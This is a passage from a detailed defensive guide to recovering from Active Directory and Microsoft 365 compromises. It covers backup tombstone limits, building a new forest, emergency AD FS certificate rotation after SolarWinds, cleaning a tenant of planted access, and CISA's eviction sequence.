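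7. **Regrow the forest.** They install the remaining controllers afresh, and each copies the directory from a restored one. The sites and applications that the business needs most come first.

The resets in step 5 lock out a thief and also help isolate old controllers. In a large company nobody can be certain that every old controller is off, and one may come back online in a branch office during the recovery. It will not exchange data with the restored directory once that directory has new keys and no record of it, though Microsoft adds that only switching off the old controllers guarantees this. A forgotten controller allowed Maersk to recover from a destructive attack, but after quiet tampering such a machine could bring the intruder's changes back.

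The rule of one controller per domain has a similar purpose. Quest, which sells directory recovery software, also offers the option of faithfully restoring many controllers, but warns that this carries a higher risk of bringing back unwanted data. Each additional backup is another file that the team has to trust. Building the other controllers from a single copy takes longer, but the team has only one copy to examine in each domain.

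#### What a restored directory does to everything else

Restoring the directory undoes every change made to it since the backup but leaves the rest of the network as it was. Microsoft's guide gives the example of Amy, an employee hired after the backup, whose account disappears in the restore. The permissions on the file servers remain, however, and they identify her by the number the directory gave her account. The restored directory has no record of using that number and could assign it to the next person the company hires, who would then have access to Amy's files. Administrators therefore move the counter for new accounts forward by 100,000 before they create any.

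Restoring the directory would also remove any account that an intruder created after the backup, but not the programs that the intruder left on servers and workstations.

Restoring a backup also undoes any later password changes, so staff need either the passwords they had when the backup was made or new ones. Computers change their own passwords too. If the backup is a hundred days old, most of them may have changed theirs more than twice since, and somebody would have to reconnect them by hand. At Maersk this hardly mattered, because the data on the drive was only days old and the company was reinstalling its computers anyway.

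Microsoft developed the procedure for many kinds of failure, including faulty scripts and administrators' mistakes. An older version, *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest*, lists attacks among the possible causes but explicitly excludes security recommendations for a hacked forest. The current version has more on this, such as the advice on managed service accounts, but it still assumes that the organization has a backup from before the trouble began.

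### Backups that expire before anyone finds the intruder

Microsoft recommends restoring from a backup made a few days before the failure. That date is easy to find after a destructive attack, but if an intruder has quietly tampered with the directory, the backup has to predate their first change, which may have been months or years earlier.

Directory backups also have a limited life. When an administrator deletes an account, AD keeps a marker called a tombstone so that the deletion reaches every controller. The controllers discard the marker after a set period, the tombstone lifetime. A controller restored from an older backup would still have the account, and the other controllers would have no record of the deletion. Veeam's *Before You Begin*, the manual for a commercial backup product, warns that restoring from such a backup can stop controllers from exchanging updates.

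Microsoft's *AD DS* (2012) gives the default lifetime as 180 days. Forests that began on older versions of Windows may still have a limit of 60 days, because upgrading the servers does not change it. Administrators can set a longer period, such as Microsoft's example of 365 days. If the directory's recycle bin is on, a second setting also applies, and a backup lasts only as long as the shorter of the two.

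Suppose an intruder enters on 1 January and changes the directory that day. The company discovers the intrusion 270 days later, on 28 September. With the default 180-day limit, the oldest backup it can use is from 1 April, when the intruder had already been inside for 90 days. The last clean backup, from 31 December, expired at the end of June. The company therefore has no backup that is both clean and usable, even if it followed every recommendation about making backups.

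The table shows the same calculation for shorter stays, assuming that the company makes a backup every day and keeps them all.

| Time from the intruder's first change to discovery | Age of the last clean backup | Limit of 60 days | Limit of 180 days | Limit of 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6 days | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| 100 days | 101 days | Expired | Usable | Usable |
| 270 days | 271 days | Expired | Expired | Usable |

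The last clean backup keeps aging after the company finds the intruder. If that happens on day 170, the backup has nine days left, and investigators may need longer than that to establish when the intruder arrived. The company should copy its oldest backups to safe storage at once and prepare the restore while the investigation continues.

Extending the limit to 365 days takes a single command, but an administrator has to run it well before an attack. A longer limit preserves existing tombstones but cannot bring back those the controllers have already discarded, so a directory raised from 180 days would need about six more months to hold a full year of them. The company also has to store a year of backups where an intruder cannot reach them, because each backup contains a password key for every user.

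A forest with only one domain is an exception. Microsoft's *Useful shelf life of a system-state backup of Active Directory* says that if every controller in such a forest is lost, an organization can restore one from a backup of any age and copy the rest from it. No surviving controller has a record of deletions that conflicts with the backup. The document rules this out for a forest with several domains. By the same logic, a company with one domain could shut down all its controllers for good and restore the backup from 31 December in the example above, though it would lose nine months of changes. The document dates from the time of Windows Server 2003, so a recovery team should try this on an isolated network before relying on it.

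Even an expired backup may help with repairs, because a Microsoft tool can open its directory data for reading without restoring it. Microsoft suggests the tool for finding the last safe backup, but investigators could also use it to compare the old groups and permissions with the current ones and look into any differences that nobody can explain.

### Building a new forest

Without a clean backup, the organization has to repair the live directory or move to a new one. Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* gives repair little chance of success. Once an attacker has had privileged access to a domain controller, nobody can make the directory completely trustworthy again without a known good backup or a record of every change the attacker made. Reinstalling the domain controllers does not help, because each new one copies the directory, including the attacker's changes, from the others.

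Microsoft's alternative is to build a new, usually small forest, which it calls "pristine", for whatever the organization most needs to protect. The organization assumes that the old forest is compromised and moves people and data out of it under strict rules.

- **Trust runs one way.** The old forest may accept identities from the new one, so staff who have moved can still open files on old servers. The new forest never accepts identities from the old one.
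- **Accounts are new.** In an ordinary migration, each account carries a list of its former identifiers so that it keeps its old access. An intruder may have added an administrator's identifier to that list. Microsoft therefore recommends creating fresh accounts and using separate software to match them with the old ones.
- **Machines stay behind.** Administrators install new servers and workstations, and copy only data to them. They set the permissions on that data again, using the groups in the new forest.
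- **Old software stays behind too.** If a program cannot run on a current system, the organization replaces it or leaves it in the old forest.

These rules keep hidden changes from being copied along with the accounts, but they depend on people deciding correctly who should have access. If staff copy the old group memberships without checking them, they can bring an intruder's account into the new forest, where it looks like an ordinary employee's. Payroll records are a better source than the old directory for the list of people.

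People will also have to work in both forests for some time. If someone types a new password on an old computer, an intruder who is still there may capture it. NotPetya spread by collecting passwords from computers' memory. Staff who have moved should therefore use new workstations to reach the old systems, and administrators should never sign in to an old machine with a new account.

Microsoft allows an organization to keep the old forest for years and let it shrink, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe destroying the old domain once the new one is ready. Microsoft's plan is easier for a large company with programs that nobody can replace, but the intruder may keep control of everything left in the old forest, and the last systems to move may include some that the business cannot run without. Setting a date for switching off the old forest would force somebody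 to decide what happens to those systems.

### Choosing between the three routes

| Route | Main cost | Time | What the intruder may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the live directory | Examining every account and permission | A few days for most resets; no clear end to the search | Any change that investigators miss; the DPAPI backup key |
| Restore from a backup | All changes since the backup; an outage | Nine days at Maersk; Powell's target is 24 hours | Changes older than the backup; programs on other machines; the DPAPI backup key |
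| Build a new forest and migrate | New accounts, servers and applications; two directories at once | Several days for a simple domain, several weeks or longer for a large one, by Brown's estimate | Everything left in the old forest; anything copied across unchecked |

Repair appeals to managers because it keeps the business running. It suits an organization with good logs that the intruder could not reach and that show the intrusion was brief. Without such logs, the organization cannot tell whether the repair missed something.

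Restoring a surviving copy is the best choice after an attack that only destroyed the directory, or after an intrusion with a firm starting date, if a backup exists from before it. If the intruder may have copied the directory, the restored version still needs all the resets that a live one would.

A new forest is the safest of the three routes after a long or undated intrusion, and the only one with a new DPAPI backup key. It is also the slowest, and an organization that has lost everything can rarely wait weeks for its staff to sign in. A company could combine routes by restoring an imperfect copy to get people working and replacing the copy's secrets. It would use this as a temporary directory while moving its administrators and most sensitive data into a new forest. This costs more than restoring alone, and managers may lose interest in finishing the move once business is back to normal.

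None of the three routes fixes the flaws that let the attacker in, and Microsoft points out that this is true even of a return to a known good state. Maersk could have restored its directory perfectly and lost it again the following week if the same worm had reached its domain controllers and the passwords had not changed.

### Nevada in 2025

Ransomware hit the state government of Nevada in August 2025. Meny (2025), writing for the governor's office in *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, reported that the state restored its services in 28 days, paid no ransom and recovered about 90% of the affected data. He credited playbooks and vendor agreements that the state had already prepared. The Associated Press reported in *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report* that the recovery cost at least $1.5 million, which insurance paid.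 While services were down, residents could not get driver's licences and employers could not run background checks on new staff.

The state's after-action report traces the attack to 14 May, when, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, a state employee downloaded an administration tool from a fake website that the attacker had advertised on Google. The tool installed a back door. On 26 June the state's antivirus software quarantined the tool, but the back door stayed active.

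With dates like these, an organization could easily choose the wrong backup. If a recovery team had dated the attack from the ransomware and restored a directory from a few days earlier, the intruder would already have been inside for more than two months when that backup was made. If the team had found the antivirus alert and chosen a backup from 23 June, the intruder would still have been inside for almost six weeks. Only a backup from before 14 May was certain to be free of this intruder's changes.

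With the default limit of 180 days, a directory backup from 13 May would have been usable until 9 November, long after the state finished its recovery. In an older forest with the 60-day limit, it would have expired on 12 July, before anyone knew of the attack.

The team could also restore the files and the directory from different dates. Licence records and other files are most useful from the latest backup that the ransomware did not reach, while the directory is safest from before the break-in. Combining them creates the mismatches that Microsoft describes, because recent files will carry permissions for people who have no account in a directory from May. Somebody has to recreate those accounts and reassign the permissions, but that is far less work than re-entering three months of public records.

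A backup from before 14 May is also older than necessary if the intruder took weeks to get from one employee's computer to a domain controller. Logs showing the intruder's first sign-in to a controller would justify using a later backup and save some of that work. If the intruder could have deleted those logs, the earlier backup is safer.

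## Replacing cloud signing keys and cleaning tenants after SolarWinds

A company can rebuild its directory as Maersk did and still have an intruder reading its mail in Microsoft 365, because a Microsoft 365 tenant accepts any token signed with a key it trusts. The intruders in the SolarWinds campaign exploited this, and Microsoft responded in December 2020 with a guide to recovering from such an attack.

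### From a software update to Microsoft 365

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages network devices. Intruders broke into its network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In February 2020 they began planting a back door in a file that went out with Orion updates, and customers could download the infected versions from late March to early June. The back door did nothing for about two weeks after installation, then collected information about the customer's network, which the intruders used to decide whether to go further. SolarWinds estimates that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update and that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. A National Security Council official told GAO that the victims included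 nine federal agencies.

A cybersecurity firm discovered the campaign in November 2020 and made it public in December. The White House attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* says that the SVR got into some networks without Orion, by guessing passwords or using poorly protected administrator accounts.

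Once inside a network, the intruders sometimes broke into its sign-in server, AD FS, stole the token-signing key and forged tokens for Microsoft 365. They also added or altered trusted domains in tenants so that the tenants would accept identities confirmed by a server the intruders controlled.

Password changes and multi-factor checks did not stop the forgeries. Microsoft points out that the same forgeries worked at any other cloud service or internal application that trusted the certificate, regardless of vendor. Victims could easily miss the forgeries because the signatures were genuine.

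By forging an administrator's identity, the intruders could find an application that already had permission to read mail across the organization and add their own credential to it. They could then sign in as the application without forged tokens, so replacing only the signing key would not have ended that access.

### Replacing the token-signing certificate

Microsoft's documentation uses "certificate" for both AD FS's private signing key and the matching public key, so a new token-signing certificate also means a new key.

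As with the krbtgt resets, Microsoft advises replacing the signing certificate only after the organization has regained control of its network and blocked the intruder's access to the certificate. Administrators should also work from a computer they have set up from a clean source.

In an ordinary renewal, AD FS and the services that rely on it accept the previous certificate for a while so that nobody loses access. After a theft, the thief could keep using the stolen certificate during that time. Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* therefore recommends creating two new certificates. Microsoft Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), the sign-in service behind Microsoft 365, keeps information about the previous certificate, and adding a second new one forces it to drop the stolen one.

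In the table below, A is the stolen certificate and B and C are the new ones. The third row shows the mistake of stopping after one replacement.

| Stage | AD FS signs with | Entra ID accepts | Tokens forged with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | A | A | Work |
| Administrators create B and make it the primary certificate | B | A, until they update Entra ID | Work, while genuine sign-ins may fail |
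| They update Entra ID with B only | B | B and A | Work |
| They create C and update Entra ID with B and C | B | B and C | Fail |

The two krbtgt resets need ten hours between them, but administrators can create the replacement signing keys, B and C, within minutes. Entra ID checks an AD FS token only at sign-in and then issues its own tokens, so staff who have signed in do not depend on the old signature for the rest of the day.

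The whole procedure, combining Microsoft's page with CISA's, runs as follows:

1. Record the thumbprints (short codes that identify certificates) of the current certificates on AD FS and in the tenant.
2. Create B with the "urgent" option, which makes it the primary certificate at once. Then create C without that option, so that it becomes the secondary.
3. Update Entra ID with both.
4. Delete A from AD FS, because Microsoft warns that it can still be used.
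5. Give the new public keys to every other service that accepts the company's tokens.
6. Revoke refresh tokens.
7. Check that A's thumbprint no longer appears in the tenant.

AD FS normally generates its own certificates. If the company has turned that off, it must get two certificates from a certificate authority, and it should not use one whose key the intruder may also have. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) also warns against importing backup certificates stored on the AD FS servers. CISA also recommends replacing the token-decrypting certificate twice, and both CISA and Microsoft recommend new web certificates for AD FS and its proxy server.

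Five days after the change, AD FS by default promotes C to primary. Services that have only received B will then reject sign-ins from the company's staff. In its 2020 guide, Microsoft suggests either urgently replacing the certificate a third time and then removing the secondary one, or turning off automatic rotation. The third replacement prevents an outage and is not needed to lock out the thief.

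A team should take the exact commands from Microsoft, because CISA's March 2025 instructions use an older set than Microsoft's page did a year later.

#### Partners and refresh tokens

Microsoft 365 may be only one of many services that accept the company's tokens. Some of the others fetch the current public keys from an address that AD FS publishes. For the rest, someone at the company has to send the new key to the partner that runs the service, and someone there has to install it.

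Microsoft warns that sign-ins may fail until the partners have the new certificate. A partner that still trusts the old one also accepts forgeries, and the company cannot change the partner's settings. Failed sign-ins at least reveal partners that the company forgot, because staff complain. But a partner that installs the new certificate and keeps the old one causes no complaints, so the company should ask each partner to confirm that it has deleted the old certificate.

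After a sign-in, Entra ID gives the user's application a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. An intruder who signed in with a forged identity may have a refresh token that still works after the company replaces its certificate. Administrators can revoke these tokens for every user, which signs everyone out of their phones and webmail. They should do this after the tenant has stopped accepting the old certificate, because until then the intruder can forge another identity and get a new refresh token.

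#### Finding the forged sign-ins

Entra ID's sign-in log shows how each user met the multi-factor requirement. If the log shows that a claim in the token satisfied it, but the company never set up AD FS to send such claims, Microsoft says the entry may be a strong sign that the token was forged. The entry is weak evidence of forgery if AD FS does send them.

Entra ID may also flag a forged sign-in as risky because it came from an anonymous address, or from a place too far from the user's previous sign-in for the time between them. Microsoft advises also reviewing warnings that Entra ID has already closed, since it can close one automatically when the user passes a multi-factor check. A forger who writes into the token that the user passed this check might therefore cause Entra ID to close the warning.

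### Trust that an intruder planted

Replacing the company's certificate does not lock out an intruder whose own server the tenant also trusts. Administrators therefore have to list every domain in the tenant, identify the federated ones, and compare their certificates with those on the company's AD FS servers. Any federated domain that nobody can explain is suspect, as is an unfamiliar certificate on a domain the company uses.

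Attackers continued to use the technique after the SolarWinds campaign. *Octo Tempest* (rpeckham, 2024) describes how Microsoft's incident response team deals with a criminal group that sets up federation in a tenant to impersonate any user, even where the company requires multi-factor authentication. A single command repairs this by changing the domain from "federated" to "managed", so that Entra ID authenticates the domain's users itself.

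The audit log records these changes as "Set domain authentication" and can show who made them and when. A planted domain is visible in the tenant's current settings even if the log no longer goes back to when it was added. Finding the person or account behind it also matters, because a Domain Name Administrator can add a federated domain without having the highest role, Global Administrator.

### Cutting federation and separating administrators

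Microsoft regards removing the tenant's trust in AD FS as the safest response when an organization has lost control of its signing certificate. The tenant stops accepting tokens from the organization's AD FS server, and Entra ID signs everyone in itself while the organization repairs its own network. Unlike replacing the certificate, the organization can do this before the intruder has left its internal network, because the tenant no longer accepts tokens signed with a stolen AD FS key.

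Moving sign-in from AD FS to Entra ID is disruptive, and Microsoft says it needs careful planning. Staff need credentials that Entra ID can check, and other applications that rely on AD FS have to move too. Microsoft's guide gives full steps for replacing the signing certificate but no detailed plan for the move, and some organizations may choose to replace the certificate for that reason alone.

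After a company cuts federation, account synchronization still copies users and groups from its directory into the tenant. Microsoft names federation and synchronization as the two main ways for an attack to spread from a company's network to its tenant. An intruder in the directory can use synchronization to change a user's credentials or group membership in the cloud, so Microsoft says no synchronized account or group should have administrative rights there. If the company stops synchronization during the repair, it also has to change the Entra ID setting that treats synchronized passwords as never expiring.

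Microsoft's incident response team has often found that staff used the same credentials to administer both the company's directory and its tenant, so losing control of the directory led to losing control of the tenant. In one case, an intruder broke into an internet-facing server that ran custom software for copying users between business systems. The server held the credentials of a service account with powers equal to a Global Administrator's, and the organization lost control of the tenant.

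The remedy is the separate, cloud-only administrator account that Microsoft recommends, with strong multi-factor authentication and a computer used only for administration. Microsoft's *Use cloud-only privileged accounts* rates the effort as medium and the effect on users as low, since only administrators have to change their habits. After a break-in, rpeckham goes further, creating new administrator accounts and then removing all rights from the old ones.

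Microsoft's specialists disagree about emergency accounts. rpeckham wants one or two that are exempt from the tenant's sign-in rules, in case a faulty rule locks everyone out. The response team's earlier article advises against exempting any privileged account. An emergency account with a hardware key in a safe and an alert on every sign-in would largely address both concerns.

In 2023 the response team also advised companies to retire AD FS wherever possible, and Microsoft has kept to this approach since. An edit to the guidance on 28 August 2026 only updated a link, according to Entra Diff's *Protect M365 From On Premises Attacks* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

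### Cleaning the tenant

An intruder who has had administrative rights in a tenant can leave behind many means of access that don't depend on the signing key. Replacing the certificate doesn't remove them, and most also survive password changes.

| Where the access remains | Why resetting users' passwords does not remove it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials on an application | The application signs in as itself | Every secret and certificate on applications with broad rights |
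| Consents | The application keeps the access somebody granted it | Permissions over all mail, files or directory objects |
| Administrator roles | The role belongs to the account | All powerful roles, including those below Global Administrator |
| Authentication devices | The intruder's phone can approve sign-ins or a password reset | Devices and recovery contacts added during the intrusion |
| Mailbox settings | Mail keeps flowing to other people | Rules, delegates, folder permissions and linked phones |
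| Guests and suppliers | They sign in with credentials the company does not control | Whether each one still needs access |

#### Applications

Each application connected to a tenant has an identity, called a service principal, with its own credentials and permissions. Nobody can require a second factor from it, and it has no owner who might notice strange behaviour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Malwarebytes’ Office 365 tenant* (2021) reports that the SolarWinds intruders read some internal email at the security company Malwarebytes by abusing applications with privileged access.

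Administrators can search the audit log for credentials and permissions added to applications. If the log is incomplete, they have to examine what each application can do today. Microsoft singles out permissions to change privileged users, read or send mail for everyone, open all files, or create further service principals. Applications that can create service principals need urgent attention, because an intruder who controls one can create another service principal while administrators are still checking the rest.

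A credential that an intruder added looks much like one that a developer added years ago. Responders can avoid having to tell them apart by deleting every credential on the most powerful applications and issuing new ones, but each application then stops working until its owner installs the new credential.

#### Roles, devices and mailboxes

Many organizations guard their Global Administrators closely but overlook other roles that can be used to gain the same access. A Privileged Role Administrator can make any account a Global Administrator. A Privileged Authentication Administrator can reset a Global Administrator's password or register a new device for that person. Microsoft's response team saw an intruder persuade a service-desk employee with the Privileged Authentication Administrator role to change a Global Administrator's authentication details. The intruder then reset the administrator's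 password and took over the tenant.

Octo Tempest registers its own authentication devices for ordinary users as well as administrators. rpeckham recommends reviewing every registration made during the suspected intrusion and preparing to have the affected people register again. Contact details for password recovery need the same check, because an intruder who has added a phone number there can use it to regain the account after a reset. Microsoft (2026) described a similar attack by a group it calls Storm-2949, which tricked IT staff and senior leaders into approving fraudulent multi-factor prompts, then ran a script to search the tenant for privileged accounts and applications.

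Attackers can also keep access in less noticeable ways through mailbox settings. A rule can forward messages, a delegate can read them, and a linked phone can keep receiving them. Microsoft also lists folder permissions and the right to impersonate other mailbox users. A large company has to collect these settings with a script because it has too many mailboxes to check by hand.

Sign-in rules also need review. Entra ID automatically exempts the administrator who writes a rule, so a rule that appears to cover everyone may leave out one of the most powerful accounts. Octo Tempest has also changed firewalls and given itself roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud for running servers and databases, so the review has to extend beyond mail and documents.

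#### Restoring earlier settings

For most of this period, administrators had to undo an intruder's changes by hand or with third-party tools. In March 2026, *Strengthen Identity Resilience* (Dadzie, 2026) announced a public preview of Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery. The service makes one backup a day, keeps the last five days of backups, and can list what has changed since a backup was made. Administrators can restore items including users, groups, applications, service principals and sign-in rules. An intruder cannot delete or alter the backups.

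Five days of backups would help against a criminal group that does its damage within a week, if somebody notices at once. The SolarWinds intruders were in some networks for months, so every available backup would have contained their changes. Dadzie's list also omits federated domains and mailbox rules. A company that regularly exports its tenant's settings and stores them elsewhere would have an older copy to compare against, but could not restore everything from it automatically.

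### What Mimecast replaced

Few victims have published as much about their re-keying as Mimecast, which filters and archives other companies' email. In January 2021, Mimecast learned from Microsoft that intruders had a certificate its products used to connect to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants (Mimecast, 2021). The intruders had used it to enter the tenants of a "low single-digit number" of customers. Even perfect control of their own signing keys would not have protected those customers, because the intruders came in through a supplier.

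Mimecast left the stolen certificate valid while customers moved to a new connection it had created. It used email, telephone and notices in its products to tell them to switch, and asked Microsoft to block the old certificate once a majority had done so. This kept the service running for customers who switched in time. In the meantime, Mimecast and Microsoft checked that nobody was misusing the certificate. The choice was defensible given how few customers the intruders had targeted, but it relied on Microsoft being able to see any misuse.

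The investigation then found that the intruders had queried, and might have copied, encrypted credentials that customers in the United States and the United Kingdom had stored with Mimecast. The company had no evidence that anyone had decrypted them, but advised those customers to reset them. It later discovered that the intruders had other ways into the same group of servers. Mimecast replaced all the compromised servers, the affected certificates and encryption keys, and the credentials of its employees, systems and administrators. It also stopped using Orion.

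Mimecast issued the replacement connection before it knew about every route into the network, which shows why early re-keying may need to be repeated. Mimecast did not say in its account whether the intruders could have reached the new certificate, or whether it also replaced a token-signing certificate of its own. It finished the investigation in March 2021, about two months after starting, and concluded that it had removed the intruders.

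### What GAO found at federal agencies

GAO was less certain that the intruders had left the government's systems. CISA's work with the agencies gave "a degree of confidence" that they had, but GAO warned that they might still have undiscovered access.

Much of the uncertainty came from missing logs. CISA asked agencies whether they had enough data to tell what had happened in their cloud environments over the previous 180 days. Of the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's review, eleven said yes, six said no, and one could not answer. For the other five, the question was not applicable or left blank. Fourteen agencies reported no unusual activity on their networks, but an agency with poor logs could have missed it.

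Even 180 days of logs would not have covered the whole campaign. On 13 December 2020, when the government issued its first emergency directive, they would have reached back only to 16 June, more than two months after the infected updates became available. GAO heard that some agencies kept logs for only 90 days and others kept none. Microsoft's response team now recommends keeping identity system logs for two years or more.

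CISA required agencies with signs of follow-on activity to carry out a full eviction by July 2021, which included disconnecting from the internet for three to five days. By August, four agencies had finished the preparatory steps and had either completed or planned the eviction "with deviations". CISA had said that full eviction required every step, so these agencies accepted some risk. GAO does not describe the deviations, so outsiders cannot tell how much.

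### Cleaning a tenant or replacing it

Microsoft recommends a new tenant during a recovery only so that investigators and a few key employees can talk and share files where the intruder cannot read their plans. It describes cleaning the tenant where everybody else works.

Cleaning is more likely to succeed in a tenant than in Active Directory. Microsoft runs the servers and holds the keys that sign the tenant's own tokens, so an intruder with the highest role can change settings but cannot copy the password database, as they could from a domain controller. The damage should therefore be visible in the settings, which Microsoft's response team retrieves through an API at the start of an investigation. A tenant also has no key like Active Directory's DPAPI backup key, whose theft would make it permanently unsafe.

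It is hard to know what the tenant's settings should be. If a company has 2,000 applications, no record of who approved them and logs for only the last month, an investigator can list every permission but can't tell which ones the intruder added. Replacing the tenant then becomes reasonable, particularly if the intruder had the highest level of control for months. It may be the only choice if the intruder has destroyed the tenant or nobody can regain an administrator's account.

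As with a new forest, moving to a new tenant requires staff to decide who and what should have access, because copying everything unchecked would also copy any access the attacker had added. Staff who know enough to do this correctly could also clean most of the old tenant. The advantage of moving is that an application they overlook gets left behind instead of keeping its access.

Migrating to a new tenant takes a lot of work because almost everything in a tenant refers to that tenant. The company has to create new accounts, move mail and files, enrol computers and phones again, and ask partners to invite its staff again. Its internet domain name can belong to only one tenant at a time, so mail has to switch over at a set moment. Each application needs a new registration and new credentials. If each application takes one working day, a company with 300 of them would need a team of 20 for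 three weeks for this step alone.

Neither Mimecast's report nor GAO's review describes a SolarWinds victim that replaced its whole tenant. The case for replacement therefore rests on argument, since neither source reports how long it takes or whether it keeps an intruder out. Microsoft accepts that an organization can regain control with high confidence even after an incomplete investigation, though this causes heavy disruption. In its experience, most organizations choose to repair what the investigation has found.

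### When the provider loses its own key

All these repairs assume that the cloud provider's own keys are safe. In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that intruders it linked to China had forged tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, business mailboxes accepted them too, and the intruders read mail at about 25 organizations, including the US State Department. No customer could have repaired this by resetting passwords, replacing an AD FS certificate or moving to a new tenant, because every tenant relies on the provider's keys. Only Microsoft could block the stolen key, fix the flaw and issue new keys. The State Department discovered the intrusion from logs of access to its mailboxes, which suggests that customers benefit from keeping detailed logs. They can also encrypt their most sensitive data with keys that the provider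 does not hold. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key.

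## The order of an eviction

A company can carry out every repair described so far correctly and still reveal its new passwords and keys to the intruder by doing the repairs in the wrong order. If it emails temporary passwords to staff while the intruder is reading their mail, or resets the krbtgt key on a domain controller that the intruder still controls, it will have to do the work again.

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (May 2021) sets out steps for US federal agencies that had used affected versions of Orion and found signs that the intruders had gone beyond Orion. The steps fall into three phases: before, during and after the eviction. CISA told the agencies to carry out every step in order, and encouraged companies and local governments to use the guidance too. An agency that later found such signs had 90 days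 from the discovery to finish.

### Before the eviction

An agency first decides which of its systems the eviction has to cover. CISA treats all machines that share a trust or any account credentials with an affected Orion server as one network. An office in another city therefore belongs to the network if one administrator's password works in both places. The agency also lists its identity providers and every system that accepts their sign-ins.

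Next the agency traces which other systems the credentials on the Orion server give access to. Suppose the server stored a network administrator's password, the same account signed in to the backup server, and the backup server held copies of the directory. An intruder could then get from a monitoring tool to every password key in the domain in two moves. If the agency can't confirm that all the activity by these accounts was legitimate, CISA advises it to assume that the intruder had the most powerful credentials on the Orion server.

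If an intruder has held administrators' credentials or forged cloud tokens, CISA treats everything inside the trust boundary as compromised. Removing individual implants or accounts will probably not get the intruder out, and CISA considers a full rebuild the safest course in many cases. The steps below mostly repair an existing directory, so an agency that chooses to rebuild also needs a plan for moving to a new forest.

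The agency collects evidence while the intruder is still active. It increases logging on its most valuable machines and accounts, and searches for traces of techniques this group is known to use. It checks both the running and saved settings of network devices, because a malicious change in the saved copy would take effect again at the next restart. It looks for changes to applications and federation in the cloud tenant. It also records which attribute links each cloud account to its on-premises counterpart, since it will need this to reconnect the two after separating them.

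The organization then hardens the network by deleting firewall rules that nobody can justify, limiting connections between workstations and blocking domain controllers from browsing the internet. Computers have to stay switched on during the eviction to receive the changes. CISA suggests keeping laptops that connect only occasionally in a small, separate network segment until somebody has checked them.

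Throughout the eviction, CISA wants the response team to keep its messages and documents off any compromised system, where an intruder could read them and learn which back doors the team has found. This could mean new laptops, accounts with no link to the company's directory, and a phone call to someone whose voice is familiar before anyone shares the first password.

### During the eviction

The table lists CISA's eleven steps. Some of the reasons in the last column come from CISA, and the others follow from how the systems work.

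| Step | What the agency does | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts the network off from the internet | The intruder can no longer send orders or receive data |
| 2 | Resets the krbtgt password twice | The resets can take a long time to spread through a large directory |
| 3 | Removes the implants it has found | The team can do this while it waits for the resets |
| 4 | Checks the software on network devices, reloads it if possible and restarts them | Restarting them earlier could interrupt the resets |
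| 5 | Removes suspicious multi-factor devices | An intruder's device could approve sign-ins after the passwords change |
| 6 | Rebuilds machines that the intruder altered | Staff will type new passwords on them |
| 7 | Gives administrators separate accounts and dedicated workstations | Administrators need both to replace the remaining secrets safely |
| 8 | Replaces all other passwords and secrets | The machines and administrators that handle them should now be clean |
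| 9 | Separates the cloud tenant from the directory, cleans it and revokes its tokens | New cloud-only administrators have to be in place before the revocation |
| 10 | Clears stored internet addresses and restarts every computer | Computers pick up new settings and drop old tickets from memory |
| 11 | Verifies each step on each machine and account | Unfinished machines have to stay off the network |

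In step 6, CISA lets an agency keep a machine if the intruder read data on it but there is no sign that the intruder altered it. However, the agency has to treat any credentials found on a compromised machine as stolen, and any system later accessed with them as compromised. One compromised server can therefore require the agency to treat dozens of others as compromised.

The secrets listed in step 8 range from service accounts and local administrators to the keys network devices use with one another, but the list omits the certificate authority's key, the root key of managed service accounts and the DPAPI backup key. An agency that followed the list exactly could leave an intruder able to forge certificates or calculate service passwords.

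Step 9 comes late if the intruder is already in the cloud, because cutting the organization's network off from the internet does not affect its Microsoft 365 tenant, which stays online. Until the organization reaches this step, perhaps on the third or fourth day, an intruder with a stolen token-signing key can keep forging identities and reading mail. Microsoft allows federation to be removed before the intruder has left the internal network, so a second team could start on the tenant at the moment of the cut, using clean computers with their own internet connection. Within step 9, CISA also lists revoking tokens before reviewing applications. An application with a planted credential can request a new token, so the most powerful applications should be reviewed first.

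In step 10, CISA also asks agencies to make computers change their passwords every two or three days instead of every 30. Most computers would then change their password soon after receiving the setting and again two or three days later. If administrators apply the setting on the fourth day of a five-day outage, the second change will come after the network is back online. They could instead apply it as soon as they have rebuilt the machines and leave it in place for at least a week.

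### After the eviction

The agency starts by telling its senior leaders which steps it has and has not completed and what risk remains. Reconnecting to the internet depends on how confident those leaders are. CISA warns that discoveries during the eviction may add work, so it is hard to promise a fixed date for reconnecting.

Over the next 60 days, the agency re-establishes control over its administrators. Step 7 gave dedicated workstations to at least the people who run Active Directory, and now the remaining administrators get them too. Administrators' extra privileges expire after a set time and require a second factor. The agency limits remote-desktop access to named people on named machines and removes software and connections that domain controllers don't need. CISA expects this to disrupt the business, because old habits and scripts will stop working, and asks agencies to plan tests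 for what might break.

The network is therefore online for up to two months before all administrators are working under the new rules. This seems a reasonable compromise, since few organizations could stay offline that long, but the accounts that can change the directory must be under the new rules before the network is reconnected. Agencies also report any incomplete steps to CISA and keep watching for the attacker's return.

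### Which secrets depend on which

A new secret is only as safe as the machine that creates it, the route it takes to its owner, and the accounts that can change it. The graph below shows a few of these dependencies. An arrow means that an intruder who controls the item on the left can capture or forge a replacement for the item on the right.

```
administrator's workstation -> administrator's password
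administrator's password    -> domain controllers
domain controllers          -> administrator's password
domain controllers          -> krbtgt key
domain controllers          -> AD FS token-signing key
AD FS token-signing key     -> cloud refresh tokens
domain controllers          -> staff passwords
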